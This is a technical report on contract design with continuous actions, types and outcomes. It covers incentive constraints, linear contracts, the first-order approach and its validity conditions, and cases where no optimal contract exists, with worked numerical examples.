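# Contract design when actions and types are continuous: incentive constraints, computation and learning

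## The contract problem and where a continuum enters it

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party, the principal, can use payments to influence what another party, the agent, does. In the hidden-action problem, also called moral hazard, the agent bears the cost of the work and the principal benefits from the results but can't see the work itself. Results also depend on luck, so they are evidence of effort but rarely proof of it. Economists worked out the basic theory in the 1970s and 1980s, and Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström received the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for their part in it. The same model applies to sales commissions, car insurance and, lately, pay for AI services. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) describes how providers of these services can cut costs by covertly running a cheaper AI model.

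Computing the best contract is a solved problem when the agent chooses from a finite list of actions and has no private characteristics. But hours and care vary continuously, as do people's costs and abilities. Allowing for this changes the problem in several separate ways, which are easier to see after solving the finite case.

### The hidden-action model

The principal offers a contract, which the agent accepts or refuses. An agent who accepts then takes an action that the principal cannot observe. This action determines the probability of each outcome. The principal receives the reward for the outcome that occurs and pays the agent the amount the contract specifies for it.

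The finite version has n actions and m outcomes, including any null outcome worth nothing. Action i costs the agent cᵢ and leads to outcome j with probability qᵢⱼ. Outcome j is worth rⱼ to the principal, so the expected reward of action i is Rᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼrⱼ. A contract is a list of payments t₁, …, tₘ, one for each outcome. If the agent takes action i, its expected payoff is Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ − cᵢ and the principal's expected profit is Rᵢ − Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ. These add up to Rᵢ − cᵢ, the welfare that the action creates. The contract divides this welfare between the two and also affects its size, because it influences which action the agent chooses.

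The agent's best response is the action with the highest expected utility under the contract. A contract is incentive compatible (IC) for an action if no other action would give the agent higher expected utility. The participation constraint requires that the agent also expect at least the reservation utility, which is what the agent would get by refusing the contract. The usual simplification is to set the reservation utility to zero and assume that one action has zero cost. If payments are never negative, the agent can then get at least zero by accepting the contract and taking that action, so any contract that satisfies the IC constraint also satisfies the participation constraint.

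*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) uses an example small enough to solve by hand. The entries under the rewards are probabilities.

| | reward 0 | reward 1 | reward 7 | cost | expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| action 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| action 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 |

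Suppose the principal pays 0, 1 and 3 for the three outcomes. The agent expects 0 from action 1, 2 − 1 = 1 from action 2, and 8/3 − 2 = 2/3 from action 3. The agent therefore chooses action 2, and the principal keeps 4 − 2 = 2 in expectation. Action 3 would create more welfare (4 rather than 3), but the agent gets less from it under these payments.

The rule that payments cannot be negative is called limited liability. Without it the problem is trivial, because the principal could sell the whole project to the agent for 4, the highest welfare available. This is equivalent to a contract with payments of −4, −3 and 3. The agent would own the results, take action 3 and break even on average, and the principal would receive all the welfare. Few workers could afford such a deal. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (2024), a longer survey by the same three authors, describes two standard ways to exclude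 this solution. One imposes limited liability and keeps both parties risk-neutral, so that they care only about expected amounts. The other allows negative payments but makes the agent averse to risk, as much of the older economic literature does. This report uses the first by default.

### One linear program per action

The difficulty in choosing payments directly is circular: the payments determine the action, and the action determines what the payments cost. The way out is to pick the action first. For a chosen action i, the principal looks for the cheapest payments under which the agent would take it:

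minimize Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ

subject to Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σⱼ qₖⱼtⱼ − cₖ for every other action k, and tⱼ ≥ 0 for every outcome j.

Once i is fixed, the objective and constraints are linear in the payments, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even at large sizes. It has m unknowns and n − 1 incentive constraints. The principal solves one such program for each action, subtracts each minimum payment from the corresponding expected reward, and chooses the action with the largest difference. This search cannot miss a better contract, because the agent responds to any contract with one of the n actions, and the program for that action gives the cheapest way to induce it.

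Some programs have no solution. Hermalin and Katz showed in 1991 that no contract can induce an action if some random mixture of the other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes at a lower average cost. Because payments depend only on outcomes, the mixture would give the agent the same distribution of payments as the action, so the agent would prefer the mixture.

In the example, action 1 needs no payment and yields a profit of 0. Action 2 costs the agent 1, and the principal can get it for exactly that, for instance by paying 1 for each of the two better outcomes, which leaves a profit of 3. Action 3 is more interesting. The agent must prefer it to action 2, and the constraint

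t₂/6 + 5t₃/6 − 2 ≥ t₂/2 + t₃/2 − 1

simplifies to t₃ ≥ t₂ + 3. What matters is the gap between the two payments. Anything the principal pays for the middle outcome has to come on top of the payment for the best one, so the cheapest solution pays 3 for the top outcome and nothing otherwise. The expected payment is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 and the profit is 3.5, the best of the three programs. The agent ends up with 0.5 more than the cost of the action. That half unit is the price of limited liability, since selling the project would have brought the principal 4.

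At these payments the agent is indifferent between actions 2 and 3, because both leave 0.5. The standard convention is that the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour, which here means taking action 3. This convention has little effect on profit, because paying 3.01 instead of 3 makes action 3 strictly better for the agent and lowers profit by less than 0.01. Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020) point out in *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* that, more generally, the principal can approximate this behaviour as closely as desired by adding a vanishing fraction of the reward to the contract. If the agent broke ties against the principal, no contract would be optimal, because the principal could always gain by moving the payment closer to 3, for example from 3.01 to 3.005.

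### How profit jumps

Many real contracts are much simpler than a full list of payments. A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share β of the principal's reward. The agent then expects βRᵢ − cᵢ from action i, which is a straight line in β. In the example the three lines are 0, 4β − 1 and 6β − 2, and the agent always takes the action whose line is highest. As β rises, the agent moves up from one action to the next on this upper envelope. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives the general formula for the share at which each move happens, which is the extra cost divided by the extra expected reward. In the example, the agent moves at (1 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 1/4 and (2 − 1)/(6 − 4) = 1/2.

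The principal's profit, (1 − β)Rᵢ, is 0 for every share β below 1/4, because the agent does nothing. At β = 1/4 the agent switches to action 2 and profit jumps to 3. Profit then falls with slope −4, because a higher share does not induce a better action, and approaches 2 just before β = 1/2. At 1/2 the agent switches to action 3 and profit jumps back to 3, then falls with slope −6, reaching 0 at β = 1. The best linear contract therefore earns 3, at either switching point. This is half a unit less than the optimal contract earns. A share of 1/2 pays 0.5 for the middle outcome and 3.5 for the top one, which gives the required gap of 3 but makes both payments 0.5 higher than in the optimal contract.

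In other examples the loss can be far larger. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen prove that with n actions the optimal contract can earn up to n times as much as the best linear one. This bound gives no guarantee when n is infinite. They also prove bounds that do not depend on n, which grow with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest expected reward, or between the highest and lowest cost.

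At a switching point the agent is indifferent between two actions, so the agent's utility does not jump there. Profit is welfare minus the agent's utility, so if the new action creates more welfare, the principal's profit jumps by the full increase. Welfare rises from 0 to 3 at the first switch and from 3 to 4 at the second, so profit jumps by 3 and then by 1.

The same happens with unrestricted payments. In *Deep Contract Design via Discontinuous Networks*, Wang, Dütting, Ivanov and colleagues (2023) describe how the incentive constraints divide the space of payments into regions, one for each action. Profit is an affine function of the payments inside each region and can jump at the borders. They also show that the best contract lies on a border, because inside a region the principal can keep lowering payments without changing the action until the agent is about to switch. In the example,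 payments of 0, 0 and 3 earn 3.5, while payments of 0, 0 and 2.99 earn about 2.5. The jumps matter in practice because the optimum is right beside a drop in profit.

With a linear contract, it is safer to set the share slightly too high than slightly too low. A share just above a switching point costs the principal slightly more than necessary, while a share just below it loses the whole jump in profit. When a contract has several payments, raising one of them slightly can also reduce profit sharply. If the middle payment rises from 0 to 0.01 and the top one stays at 3, the gap between them is too small, so the agent drops to action 2 and profit falls by about 1.

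### Four places for a continuum

A continuum can enter through the agent's actions, the agent's private characteristics, the outcomes, or the contracts on offer. Its effect differs in each case, and the case described as a "continuous model" is not always the same one from paper to paper.

If actions fill an interval, there are infinitely many linear programs, each with infinitely many incentive constraints, one for each alternative action. The shortcut for linear contracts also stops working. Klimm, Lippke and Warode (2026) observe in *The Complexity of Continuous Contract Design over Polymatroids* that with a finite list of actions, the principal has to check only the finitely many shares at which the agent switches actions. Continuous effort, however, can respond to every change in the share.

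The agent's type, written θ, is a private characteristic such as the cost per unit of effort. Different types may respond to the same contract with different actions, so the principal may do better by offering a menu, a set of contracts from which the agent picks one. The agent's choice reveals something about the type. Incentive compatibility now covers both the choice from the menu and the action that follows. The method of the previous pages becomes hard to apply even with finitely many types because, as Guruganesh and colleagues note, it needs one linear program for each way of assigning actions to types. Three actions and ten types already require 59,049 programs. With an interval of types, each assignment is a function from that interval to the set of actions.

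When outcomes are continuous, the number of incentive constraints stays the same, but there are more unknowns because the contract is a function of the outcome instead of a list of m numbers. Restricting the search to linear contracts reduces the unknowns to one, the agent's share of the reward. For a given share, the agent's choice depends only on each action's expected reward and cost. *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (Zhu, Bates, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses this restriction for outcomes that can take any value from 0 to 1.

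The space of contracts is continuous even in the finite model, since payments are real numbers. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) studies an agent with only two actions, but the principal still chooses from a continuum of contracts. When the principal knows the costs and probabilities, linear programs can handle the continuous payments. The continuum matters when the principal knows neither and has to find a good contract by offering contracts in sequence and observing the outcomes.

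The standard measure of success in that setting is regret, which is T times the expected profit of the best fixed contract minus the principal's total expected profit over T rounds. In the three-action example, a principal who offers a share of 0.24 for 100 rounds earns nothing and has a regret of 300 against the best linear contract, although the share is only 0.01 too low. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, stress that an ordinary grid of payments has the same problem, since a grid point can lie very close to a near-optimal contract and still induce a different action. They also show that their worst-case regret arises with a single type and finitely many actions, so jumps and a continuum of contracts are enough to make learning slow, even without continuous effort or private types.

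### Continuous effort, with and without jumps

A continuum of actions sometimes eases these difficulties. Zuo (2024), in *New Perspectives in Online Contract Design*, considers a task that either succeeds, with a reward of 1, or fails, with a reward of 0. The agent chooses an effort a between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success, at a cost c(a). With only two outcomes, a linear contract is as good as any other. An agent who receives a share β of the reward maximizes βa − c(a), and so chooses the effort at which marginal cost equals the share, β = c′(a). If the cost is a²/2, this gives a = β. A small increase in the share then brings a small increase in effort, and profit is the smooth curve β(1 − β), which peaks at 1/4 when β = 1/2.

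Profit jumps if the agent in the same example can choose only efforts of 0, 1/2 and 1. The agent then switches to a higher effort at shares of 1/4 and 3/4, and profit rises from 0 to 3/8 at the first switch. With eleven evenly spaced levels there are ten jumps, none larger than 1/10, and profit approaches the continuous curve as the number of levels grows. The principal can earn 3/8 with three levels but only 1/4 when effort is continuous, because a short list leaves the agent fewer ways to deviate. Klimm and colleagues warn that anyone who discretizes effort has to control how the approximation changes the agent's incentives.

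Even when the agent's response is continuous, the best share can be hard to find. Klimm and colleagues study an agent who divides limited capacity among several activities. With quadratic costs, the agent's best response is unique and changes continuously with the share. Yet in one of their examples, with two activities, profit has two separate peaks, 161 at a share of 4/27 and 162 at a share of 1/3. Between them, the first activity reaches its limit and total capacity is exhausted, so over part of that range a higher share gains the principal nothing. A principal who adjusts the share only as long as profit rises could therefore stop at the lower peak.

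Even when effort is continuous, the agent in the model of Klimm and colleagues responds in steps if costs are linear. In the success-or-failure task, if effort a costs a/2, an agent with share β gains (β − 1/2)a. The agent therefore makes no effort until the share reaches 1/2, and then makes the maximum effort. Profit jumps from 0 to 1/2 at that point, as it would with two actions.

A subtler case goes back to James Mirrlees, one of the founders of the theory. Bai, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs*, reproduce his example, which strips the problem down to a number x that the principal sets and an action a that the agent chooses. The agent maximizes

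x·exp(−(a + 1)²) + exp(−(a − 1)²).

For x near 1 this function has two peaks, one close to a = −1 and one close to a = 1. While x is below 1, the right-hand peak is higher and the agent chooses a near 1. Once x passes 1, the left-hand peak is higher, and the best response jumps from about 0.957 to about −0.957. The principal wants x close to 2 and a close to 1, and loses (x − 2)² + (a − 1)². The best choice is x = 1, where the jump occurs. If x is even slightly larger, the loss rises from about 1.0 to about 4.8. Both functions are smooth and the action set is a continuum, but the optimum is still at a discontinuity in the principal's payoff, as in the three-action example.

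*Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (2025) finds two humps even in a standard model with normally distributed output and a risk-averse agent. When the reservation utility is low, limited liability puts a kink in the wage, and the agent's expected utility can have several local maxima in effort.

The jumps in all these examples happen at a contract under which two distant actions tie for the agent's best response. No such tie occurs with the cost a²/2. It is therefore useful to check whether the agent's problem in a continuous model has a single peak under every contract the principal might offer. Zuo gives a sufficient condition for a single peak when contracts never pay less for a better outcome. Roughly, the agent's cost must curve upwards more strongly, by a fixed margin, than the probabilities of reaching each level of output do. If those probabilities also change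 at a bounded rate with effort, profit is Lipschitz in the payments, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the change in the contract. A single peak also justifies the first-order approach, which replaces the infinitely many incentive constraints with one condition on marginal effort.

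## Effort on an interval: replacing infinitely many constraints by one

Suppose the principal wants a particular effort a₀ from an interval of possible efforts. As in much of the older literature, the agent is averse to risk, so utility u(W) from wealth W rises by less with each further dollar. Let w₀ be the agent's initial wealth, w(y) the wage for output y, and f(y|a) the probability density of output when effort is a. The agent's expected utility from effort a is

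U(a) = ∫ u(w₀ + w(y)) f(y|a) dy − c(a).

The principal wants the wage schedule with the lowest expected cost at a₀. Wages cannot be negative, and U(a₀) must be at least the reservation utility Ū and at least U(a) for every other effort a in the interval.

The first-order approach replaces the comparisons with every other effort by the single condition U′(a₀) = 0. Any best response inside the interval satisfies this condition, so the new problem allows every contract that the old one did and possibly more. Its cheapest contract therefore costs no more than the true optimum. If the agent chooses a₀ when offered that contract, the principal has found the optimum. If the agent chooses a different effort, the contract fails to induce a₀, and its cost is only a lower bound on the cost of doing so.

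### The wage formula

The relaxed problem has two constraints besides limited liability, so it needs two multipliers, λ for the reservation utility and μ for the condition on marginal effort. The Lagrangian is

∫ w(y) f(y|a₀) dy + λ[Ū − U(a₀)] − μU′(a₀).

The wage for one output y enters this expression only through the integrands at y, so the principal can choose each wage separately. Write fₐ for the derivative of the density with respect to effort. The terms that contain w(y) are

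w(y) f(y|a₀) − u(w₀ + w(y)) [λ f(y|a₀) + μ fₐ(y|a₀)].

Setting the derivative with respect to w(y) to zero and dividing by u′ and f gives the central formula of the theory:

1/u′(w₀ + w(y)) = λ + μ · fₐ(y|a₀)/f(y|a₀).

Where the formula would require a negative wage, limited liability makes the wage zero.

The left side is the marginal cost of giving the agent utility. An extra dollar adds u′ units of utility, so an extra unit costs 1/u′ dollars. The ratio on the right is the score, the rate at which the log of the density changes with effort. It is positive for outputs that become more likely when effort rises slightly, negative for those that become less likely, and zero on average at a₀. When output is normal with mean a and standard deviation σ, the score is (y − a₀)/σ², so when output is noisier, a given deviation from a₀ is weaker evidence of effort and changes the right-hand side less.

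The wages look as if the principal were testing a₀ against slightly lower effort and paying according to the evidence, even though the contract is supposed to make the agent choose a₀. Under the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP), the score increases with output, so higher output is always stronger evidence of higher effort. Wages then rise with output as long as μ is positive. Kirkegaard (2017), in *A unifying approach to incentive compatibility in moral hazard problems*, credits the proof that μ is positive to Ian Jewitt and notes that the proof doesn't require the first-order approach to be valid.

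With log utility, 1/u′(W) is W, so when output is normal the wage is λ + μ(y − a₀)/σ² − w₀ where that is positive and zero elsewhere. Like a stock option, this contract pays nothing below some level of output and a fixed amount per dollar above it. If the agent is risk-neutral, the left side of the formula is the same at every wage, so the formula cannot hold at outputs with different scores. The principal then wants to concentrate pay where the score is highest, which is why the best contract in the three-action example paid only for the top outcome.

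### When a zero derivative misleads

A smooth function has a zero derivative at its highest point, but also at lower peaks and valley bottoms. Kirkegaard (2012), in *Local Incentive Compatibility in Moral Hazard Problems*, gives a small example in which the method fails for this reason. A project is worth 9.4 to the principal if it succeeds and 5 if it fails. The agent chooses effort a between 0 and 2/3, which gives him disutility a and leads to success with probability p(a) = a + (a² − a³)/2. His utility from a wage w is √w, and his reservation utility is 2.

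Let D be the extra utility that the agent gets from the success wage. Apart from a constant, the agent's expected utility is D·p(a) − a, so the first-order condition requires D = 1/p′(a). The agent can also exert no effort, and prefers a to that only if D·p(a) ≥ a. Substituting for D gives p(a)/a ≥ p′(a), which for this p holds only when a ≥ 1/2. At lower efforts, the agent would rather do nothing even though the first-order condition holds, because the total gain D·p(a) is less than the disutility of effort a.

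The first-order approach gives a contract intended to induce an effort of about 0.464, with a predicted profit of 1.033. Under that contract, the agent makes no effort and the principal earns 0.973. The optimal contract induces an effort of exactly 1/2 and yields a profit of 1.031.

James Mirrlees had made the same point with the two-peaked example described earlier, in a paper that circulated in 1975 and appeared in print only in 1999. The principal there sets a number x and wants x close to 2 and the agent's action a close to 1. Setting the derivative of the agent's objective to zero and solving for x gives

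x = e^(4a) · (1 − a)/(1 + a).

At x = 1 the agent's two equally good actions satisfy this equation, but so does a = 0, the valley between them.

A principal who relies on the equation alone picks the point on this curve with the smallest loss, x ≈ 1.99 and a ≈ 0.895, where the loss is 0.01. But at x = 1.99 the agent gets about 1.04 from an action of 0.895 and about 2.01 from one near −0.98, so the agent takes the second and the principal loses 3.9. At the true optimum, x = 1, the principal loses 1.0.

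In Mirrlees's example, the principal also can't find the optimum by listing all the solutions of the relaxed problem's optimality conditions, discarding those the agent would reject, and keeping the best of the rest. Bai and colleagues point out that the true optimum is not a stationary point of the relaxed problem, because the principal's loss keeps falling along the curve as x rises through 1. The principal stops at 1 because the agent's best response jumps there, which the first-order condition doesn't capture. For x up to 1 and actions above 0.5, however, the first-order condition and the agent's best response coincide. Bai and colleagues can therefore still use calculus if they consider only changes that lower x.

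### Conditions that make the agent's problem concave

If U(a) is concave, its derivative can be zero only at a global maximum, so the first-order approach is valid. The cost of effort usually helps, since −c(a) is concave when marginal cost rises. Concavity is harder to guarantee for the expected utility from wages, because it depends on a contract the principal has not yet worked out.

In *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, Rogerson (1985) called the approach "generally invalid" and gave two conditions that together make it valid. One is the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP), which ensures that wages never fall as output rises. The other is convexity of the distribution function, which means that for every output y, the probability F(y|a) of producing at most y is a convex function of effort a.

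We can see why this is enough by treating a rising wage schedule as a stack of small bonuses, each earned when output passes a certain level. The expected value of a bonus at y, in utility, is its size times 1 − F(y|a). If F is convex in effort, each of these expected values is concave in effort, and so is their sum. Integration by parts proves this formally. Convexity requires effort to have diminishing returns in raising the probability of reaching every output target, low or high.

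Some technologies satisfy Rogerson's convexity condition. Kirkegaard discusses a supplier who divides time between an old technology and a better one. The condition holds if effort raises the share of time spent on the better one at a decreasing rate. Normally distributed output violates the condition, because when a target is far above the agent's expected output, the first units of effort barely change the chance of reaching it and later units change it much more.

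In 1988 Jewitt gave a condition that normal output satisfies. It requires only that the expected shortfall below each output level, which is the integral of F up to that level, be convex in effort. But the agent's utility must now be a concave function of output as well as an increasing one. By the wage formula, that utility is a function ω of λ + μ times the score, where ω depends only on u. Jewitt therefore assumes that ω is concave and that the score is concave in output. Log utility satisfies the assumption on ω, as do utility functions with constant absolute risk aversion. Utility functions with constant relative risk aversion satisfy it if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is at least 1/2.

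Kirkegaard (2017) explains the relation between the two results using stochastic dominance, the standard method for ranking gambles when little is known about a person's tastes. First-order dominance applies to anyone who prefers more money to less, while second-order dominance ranks more gambles but applies only to people who also dislike risk. Rogerson's conditions parallel the first and Jewitt's the second, with the contract taking the place of the person's tastes. Stochastic dominance is relevant because the tangent to U at a₀ can be read as the expected utility from an imaginary gamble. This tangent is flat when U′(a₀) = 0, and the agent then has no profitable deviation exactly when U never rises above it.

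Jewitt's argument fails under limited liability. A wage that is zero up to some output and then rises has a kink where its slope increases, so the agent's utility cannot be concave in output there. Rogerson's argument still works with the kink, because it only requires that the wage never fall as output rises, but it excludes normally distributed output. Neither theorem therefore covers the not unusual case in which output is normally distributed and the principal cannot charge the agent for bad results.

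These conditions cannot be relaxed much if the proof uses only the general shape of the contract. Kirkegaard (2012) shows that if convexity of the distribution function fails at an intended effort, some rising contract makes the agent's marginal gain zero there even though the agent would do better with another effort. A more permissive theorem therefore has to use specific properties of the contract that the formula produces.

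Later work mostly moved to settings with more dimensions. John Conlon extended both sets of conditions in 2009 to principals who observe several signals of effort. His version of Rogerson's condition requires the probability of a set of signal combinations to be concave in effort whenever the set includes, along with each combination, all better ones. This becomes very demanding as the number of signals grows, and it must fail with enough independent and identically distributed signals. Kirkegaard (2017) replaces it with conditions that continue to hold when independent signals are added, but they require stronger assumptions on utility. He also gets results for agents with several independent tasks. Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2024), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, let the agent choose any distribution of output on a given compact set and develop a generalized first-order approach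 for this problem.

### What a better outside option changes

In *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, Eduardo Azevedo and Ilan Wolff put a condition on the reservation utility, which is less common. Their main example has normal output with a standard deviation of 50, an agent with log utility and initial wealth of 50, and an effort cost of a²/30000, all in thousands of dollars. They express the reservation utility as a reservation wage, the certain payment that would give an idle agent the same utility.

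With a reservation wage of −$1,000, the first-order approach fails. The agent would accept the contract even at a small loss, so the principal can pay nothing unless output is quite high. Giving up then becomes an attractive alternative to the intended effort. The approach is valid at all the positive reservation wages plotted, up to $50,000.

The wage formula for an intended effort of 100 shows how the change comes about. If the wage starts at an output of 100, it has to rise by about $1.13 per extra dollar of output to make the agent's marginal gain zero at the intended effort, and the reservation wage is about −$2,100. If the wage starts at an output of 50, a rise of about $0.69 per extra dollar is enough, and the reservation wage is about $9,000. The table gives the agent's expected utility under each contract, measured from the utility of doing nothing for no pay.

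| effort (thousands) | wage starts at output 100 | wage starts at output 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 50 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| 100 | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| 150 | −0.05 | 0.07 |

Both contracts satisfy the formula and the zero-derivative condition at an effort of 100. That effort is the agent's best choice under the more generous contract, but under the harsher one it is a shallow local minimum of the agent's payoff, and the agent does best by making almost no effort.

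Azevedo and Wolff prove that this pattern holds under conditions on utility and output. For a fixed intended effort, the first-order approach is valid at every feasible reservation utility above some threshold. The optimal contract then exists, is unique and follows the wage formula. The September 2026 version of their paper gives two sets of conditions, one for log utility and one for more risk-averse agents. An extension covers agents with constant relative risk aversion below the log case.

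The main requirement on output is that its density be a convex function of effort throughout a region of low-score outputs, which must be large enough in a sense the theorem makes precise. For normal output, the density is convex in effort at every output more than one standard deviation below the lowest possible effort. Normal output, log utility and a strictly convex cost together satisfy the theorem's conditions for any standard deviation. With greater risk aversion, initial wealth must also be low enough, because the agent's utility then has an upper limit and zero pay must be a severe enough threat.

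The proof begins with the kink, the point where the wage starts to rise from zero. Because the score averages zero, subtracting a constant from the agent's utility leaves the first-order condition unchanged. Let u* be the utility that the agent gets at an output with a score of zero, and s(y) the score. Then

c′(a₀) = ∫ [u(w₀ + w(y)) − u*] s(y) f(y|a₀) dy.

Wages increase with the score, so the bracket and s(y) always have the same sign and no part of the integral is negative. Outputs with zero pay contribute u* − u(w₀), the loss of utility from missing the usual wage, times a weight that depends on how much of the low end they cover. When the reservation utility rises, u* rises with it. If the zero-pay region stayed the same size, the threat of landing in it would eventually provide more incentive than the unchanged c′(a₀). The region therefore has to shrink, and the kink moves left.

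The rest of the proof shows that U becomes concave. In the low-score region, the agent gets less than u* and the density is convex in effort, so these outputs lower the second derivative of U. Above that region, the wage schedule is smooth and the utility conditions limit how strongly the agent's utility responds to the score, so the remaining positive curvature is smaller than the curvature of the effort cost. This last step follows Jewitt's reasoning, applied only where limited liability does not bind.

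The requirement on low outputs matters. Azevedo and Wolff test it with the Student-t distribution, which looks like a normal distribution in the middle but makes extreme results far more common. An extremely bad output is then weak evidence about effort, because it is almost as likely whatever the agent did. The score falls back towards zero in both tails, so the low-score region that the theorem requires does not exist. In their example, with 1.15 degrees of freedom, a scale parameter of 20 and the same wealth and cost as before, the score peaks about $21,000 above the intended effort, so the wage formula would pay less for extremely high output than for moderately high output. The first-order approach often fails in this example, even at high reservation utilities.

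### How far the older doubts still apply

Economists have usually seen the first-order approach as convenient but seldom justified. Azevedo and Wolff quote a 2017 paper by Kadan, Reny and Swinkels that calls the conditions for it "typically quite demanding". They do not dispute the mathematics behind this view. Earlier authors looked for conditions under which the approach works at every reservation utility. Any such condition must exclude the plain normal and log example, because the approach fails there at −$1,000. If the approach only has to work at sufficiently high reservation utilities, it does so for most textbook distributions.

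The theorem covers only "sufficiently high" reservation wages, so its usefulness depends on how high the threshold is. To find out, Azevedo and Wolff solved 25 numerical specifications with eight families of distributions, relative risk aversion between 0.25 and 2, and revenue on the order of $100,000. They compared each threshold with the monopsony wage, which corresponds to what the agent gets when the principal can ignore the participation constraint. Outside the Student-t cases, the approach was valid at every reservation wage above a threshold that was at most slightly higher than the monopsony wage. Some of these cases don't meet the theorem's numerical conditions, so the conditions are stricter than necessary. This is good evidence for models of the usual kind, but 25 specifications chosen by hand cannot establish how common failures are in general.

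The theorem also holds the intended effort fixed, whereas a real principal chooses it. When the agent is already well off, motivating effort is expensive, and the principal may prefer to ask for very little. Under mild assumptions, the effort that is best for the principal approaches the lowest possible level as the reservation utility grows. Azevedo and Wolff fix the effort so that this does not make their result trivial. In their experiments the principal does choose the effort, and the approach often becomes valid at even lower reservation wages than with a fixed effort, but a proof for that case is still missing.

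The old warning therefore now looks overstated for models of salaried managers with decent alternatives. It still applies where the participation constraint hardly matters and limited liability mainly determines the contract, as in the risk-neutral model described earlier, whose agent often earns more than the reservation utility. The theorem assumes risk aversion, and Azevedo and Wolff give risk-neutral counterexamples in which output meets all their conditions but the first-order approach still fails. Such models still require checking the agent's whole utility curve under the proposed contract. If the agent would do better by deviating, the principal can add the constraint for that deviation and solve again, as Azevedo and Wolff's solver does.

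## When no best contract exists, and how contracts are computed numerically

Adding constraints and solving again leads to the best contract only if one exists. One always exists in the finite model, because a linear program with a finite optimal value attains that value. When output is continuous, a best contract may not exist, even in the textbook case of normally distributed output and log utility.

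### Ever harsher punishments

In the earlier example, output has a standard deviation of 50, initial wealth is 50 and effort costs a²/30000, in thousands of dollars. Without limited liability, the principal can also take the agent's own wealth after a bad result. The principal wants an effort of 100, and the reservation wage is zero. If effort were observable, a flat wage of $19,800 would be enough. A flat wage gives no incentive when effort is hidden, but the principal can get close to it by paying the same wage almost always and ruining the agent when output falls below some very low threshold.

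Let D be the utility the agent loses when punished, and z the signed distance of the threshold from 100, in standard deviations. The agent's marginal gain from effort is D·φ(z)/50, where φ is the standard normal density. This must equal the marginal cost of 1/150, so D = 1/(3φ(z)). The expected loss from punishment is D·Φ(z) = Φ(z)/(3φ(z)), where Φ(z) is the probability of falling below the threshold. As the threshold moves down, D grows without bound, but the expected loss shrinks towards zero because the probability falls faster than the density far out in the tail.

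| agent ruined if output is below | probability at effort 100 | utility lost | expected wage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.3% | 6.2 | $28,500 |
| −50 | 0.13% | 75 | $27,100 |
| −100 | 0.003% | 2,490 | $25,500 |
| −400 | about 10⁻²³ | about 4 × 10²¹ | $22,100 |

The agent's utility is concave in effort in every row, so an effort of 100 is the best response. The expected wage keeps falling towards $19,800 but never reaches it. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees, 1999) gives general conditions under which contracts can approach the ideal outcome this closely.

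Kadan, Reny and Swinkels (2012), in *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems*, call the example economically sensible, and rare but severe penalties are familiar in practice. The later rows, however, depend on how the logarithm behaves near zero. The punishment in the first row leaves the agent about $170, and the punishment in the second leaves a minute fraction of a cent. Few people would treat the drop from $170 to almost nothing as eleven times worse than losing nearly everything.

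With log utility, the wage formula sets the agent's total wealth equal to λ plus μ times the score. The score has no lower limit when output is normally distributed, so the formula gives negative wealth at low outputs. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* concludes that this example formally meets the conditions of Jewitt's theorem, which excludes limited liability, but that the first-order approach is only vacuously valid because the relaxed problem has no solution.

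A best contract may not exist even when no output is extreme evidence of low effort. *Existence and Non-Existence in the Moral Hazard Problem* (Swinkels and Moroni, 2014) shows that for any utility function that falls to minus infinity at a finite level of wealth, as the logarithm does, no best contract exists for some effort costs. A small example with log utility suggests why. Let output y lie between 0 and 1 with density 1 + (a − 1/2)(2y − 1), and let the principal want an effort a of 1/2. The score is then 2y − 1, which never falls below −1. The formula sets wealth to λ + μ(2y − 1), and it gives the strongest incentive possible without negative wealth when wealth is proportional to output. The agent's marginal gain from effort is then 1/2. If marginal cost is 0.6, the principal has to supply the missing 0.1 by pushing the agent's wealth close to zero at the lowest outputs, and can always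 do slightly better by doing this over a smaller range of outputs and pushing wealth even closer to zero.

### Floors, caps and ties

Limited liability solves the problem if it puts a lower bound on utility. If an agent with log utility has initial wealth of 50 and wages cannot be negative, the agent's utility from money cannot fall below log 50, so D is bounded above and the threshold cannot keep moving down. A lower bound on pay alone is not enough, because an agent with log utility and no initial wealth still gets minus infinity from a wage of zero.

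If the agent is risk-neutral, there may again be no best contract, this time because of bonuses for very high output. Suppose output is normal as before, effort runs from 0 to 100, and the principal wants 100. A bonus for output above 300 pays out about once in 32,000 times at full effort and once in a billion times at zero effort. The bonus has to be enormous, but its expected value can be barely more than the cost of full effort, because an idle agent almost never collects it. Raising the threshold, and the bonus with it, brings the expected payment closer to that cost. The two can't be equal, because the agent would then do better by idling and keeping a small chance of the bonus. A cap on pay ensures that a best contract exists in this case, since the principal can't keep raising the bonus.

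Whether an optimal contract exists can also depend on how the agent breaks ties. In the three-action example, no contract would be optimal if the agent broke ties against the principal. The general existence theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the principal recommends an action and the agent follows it unless it strictly prefers another.

### What the existence theorems assume

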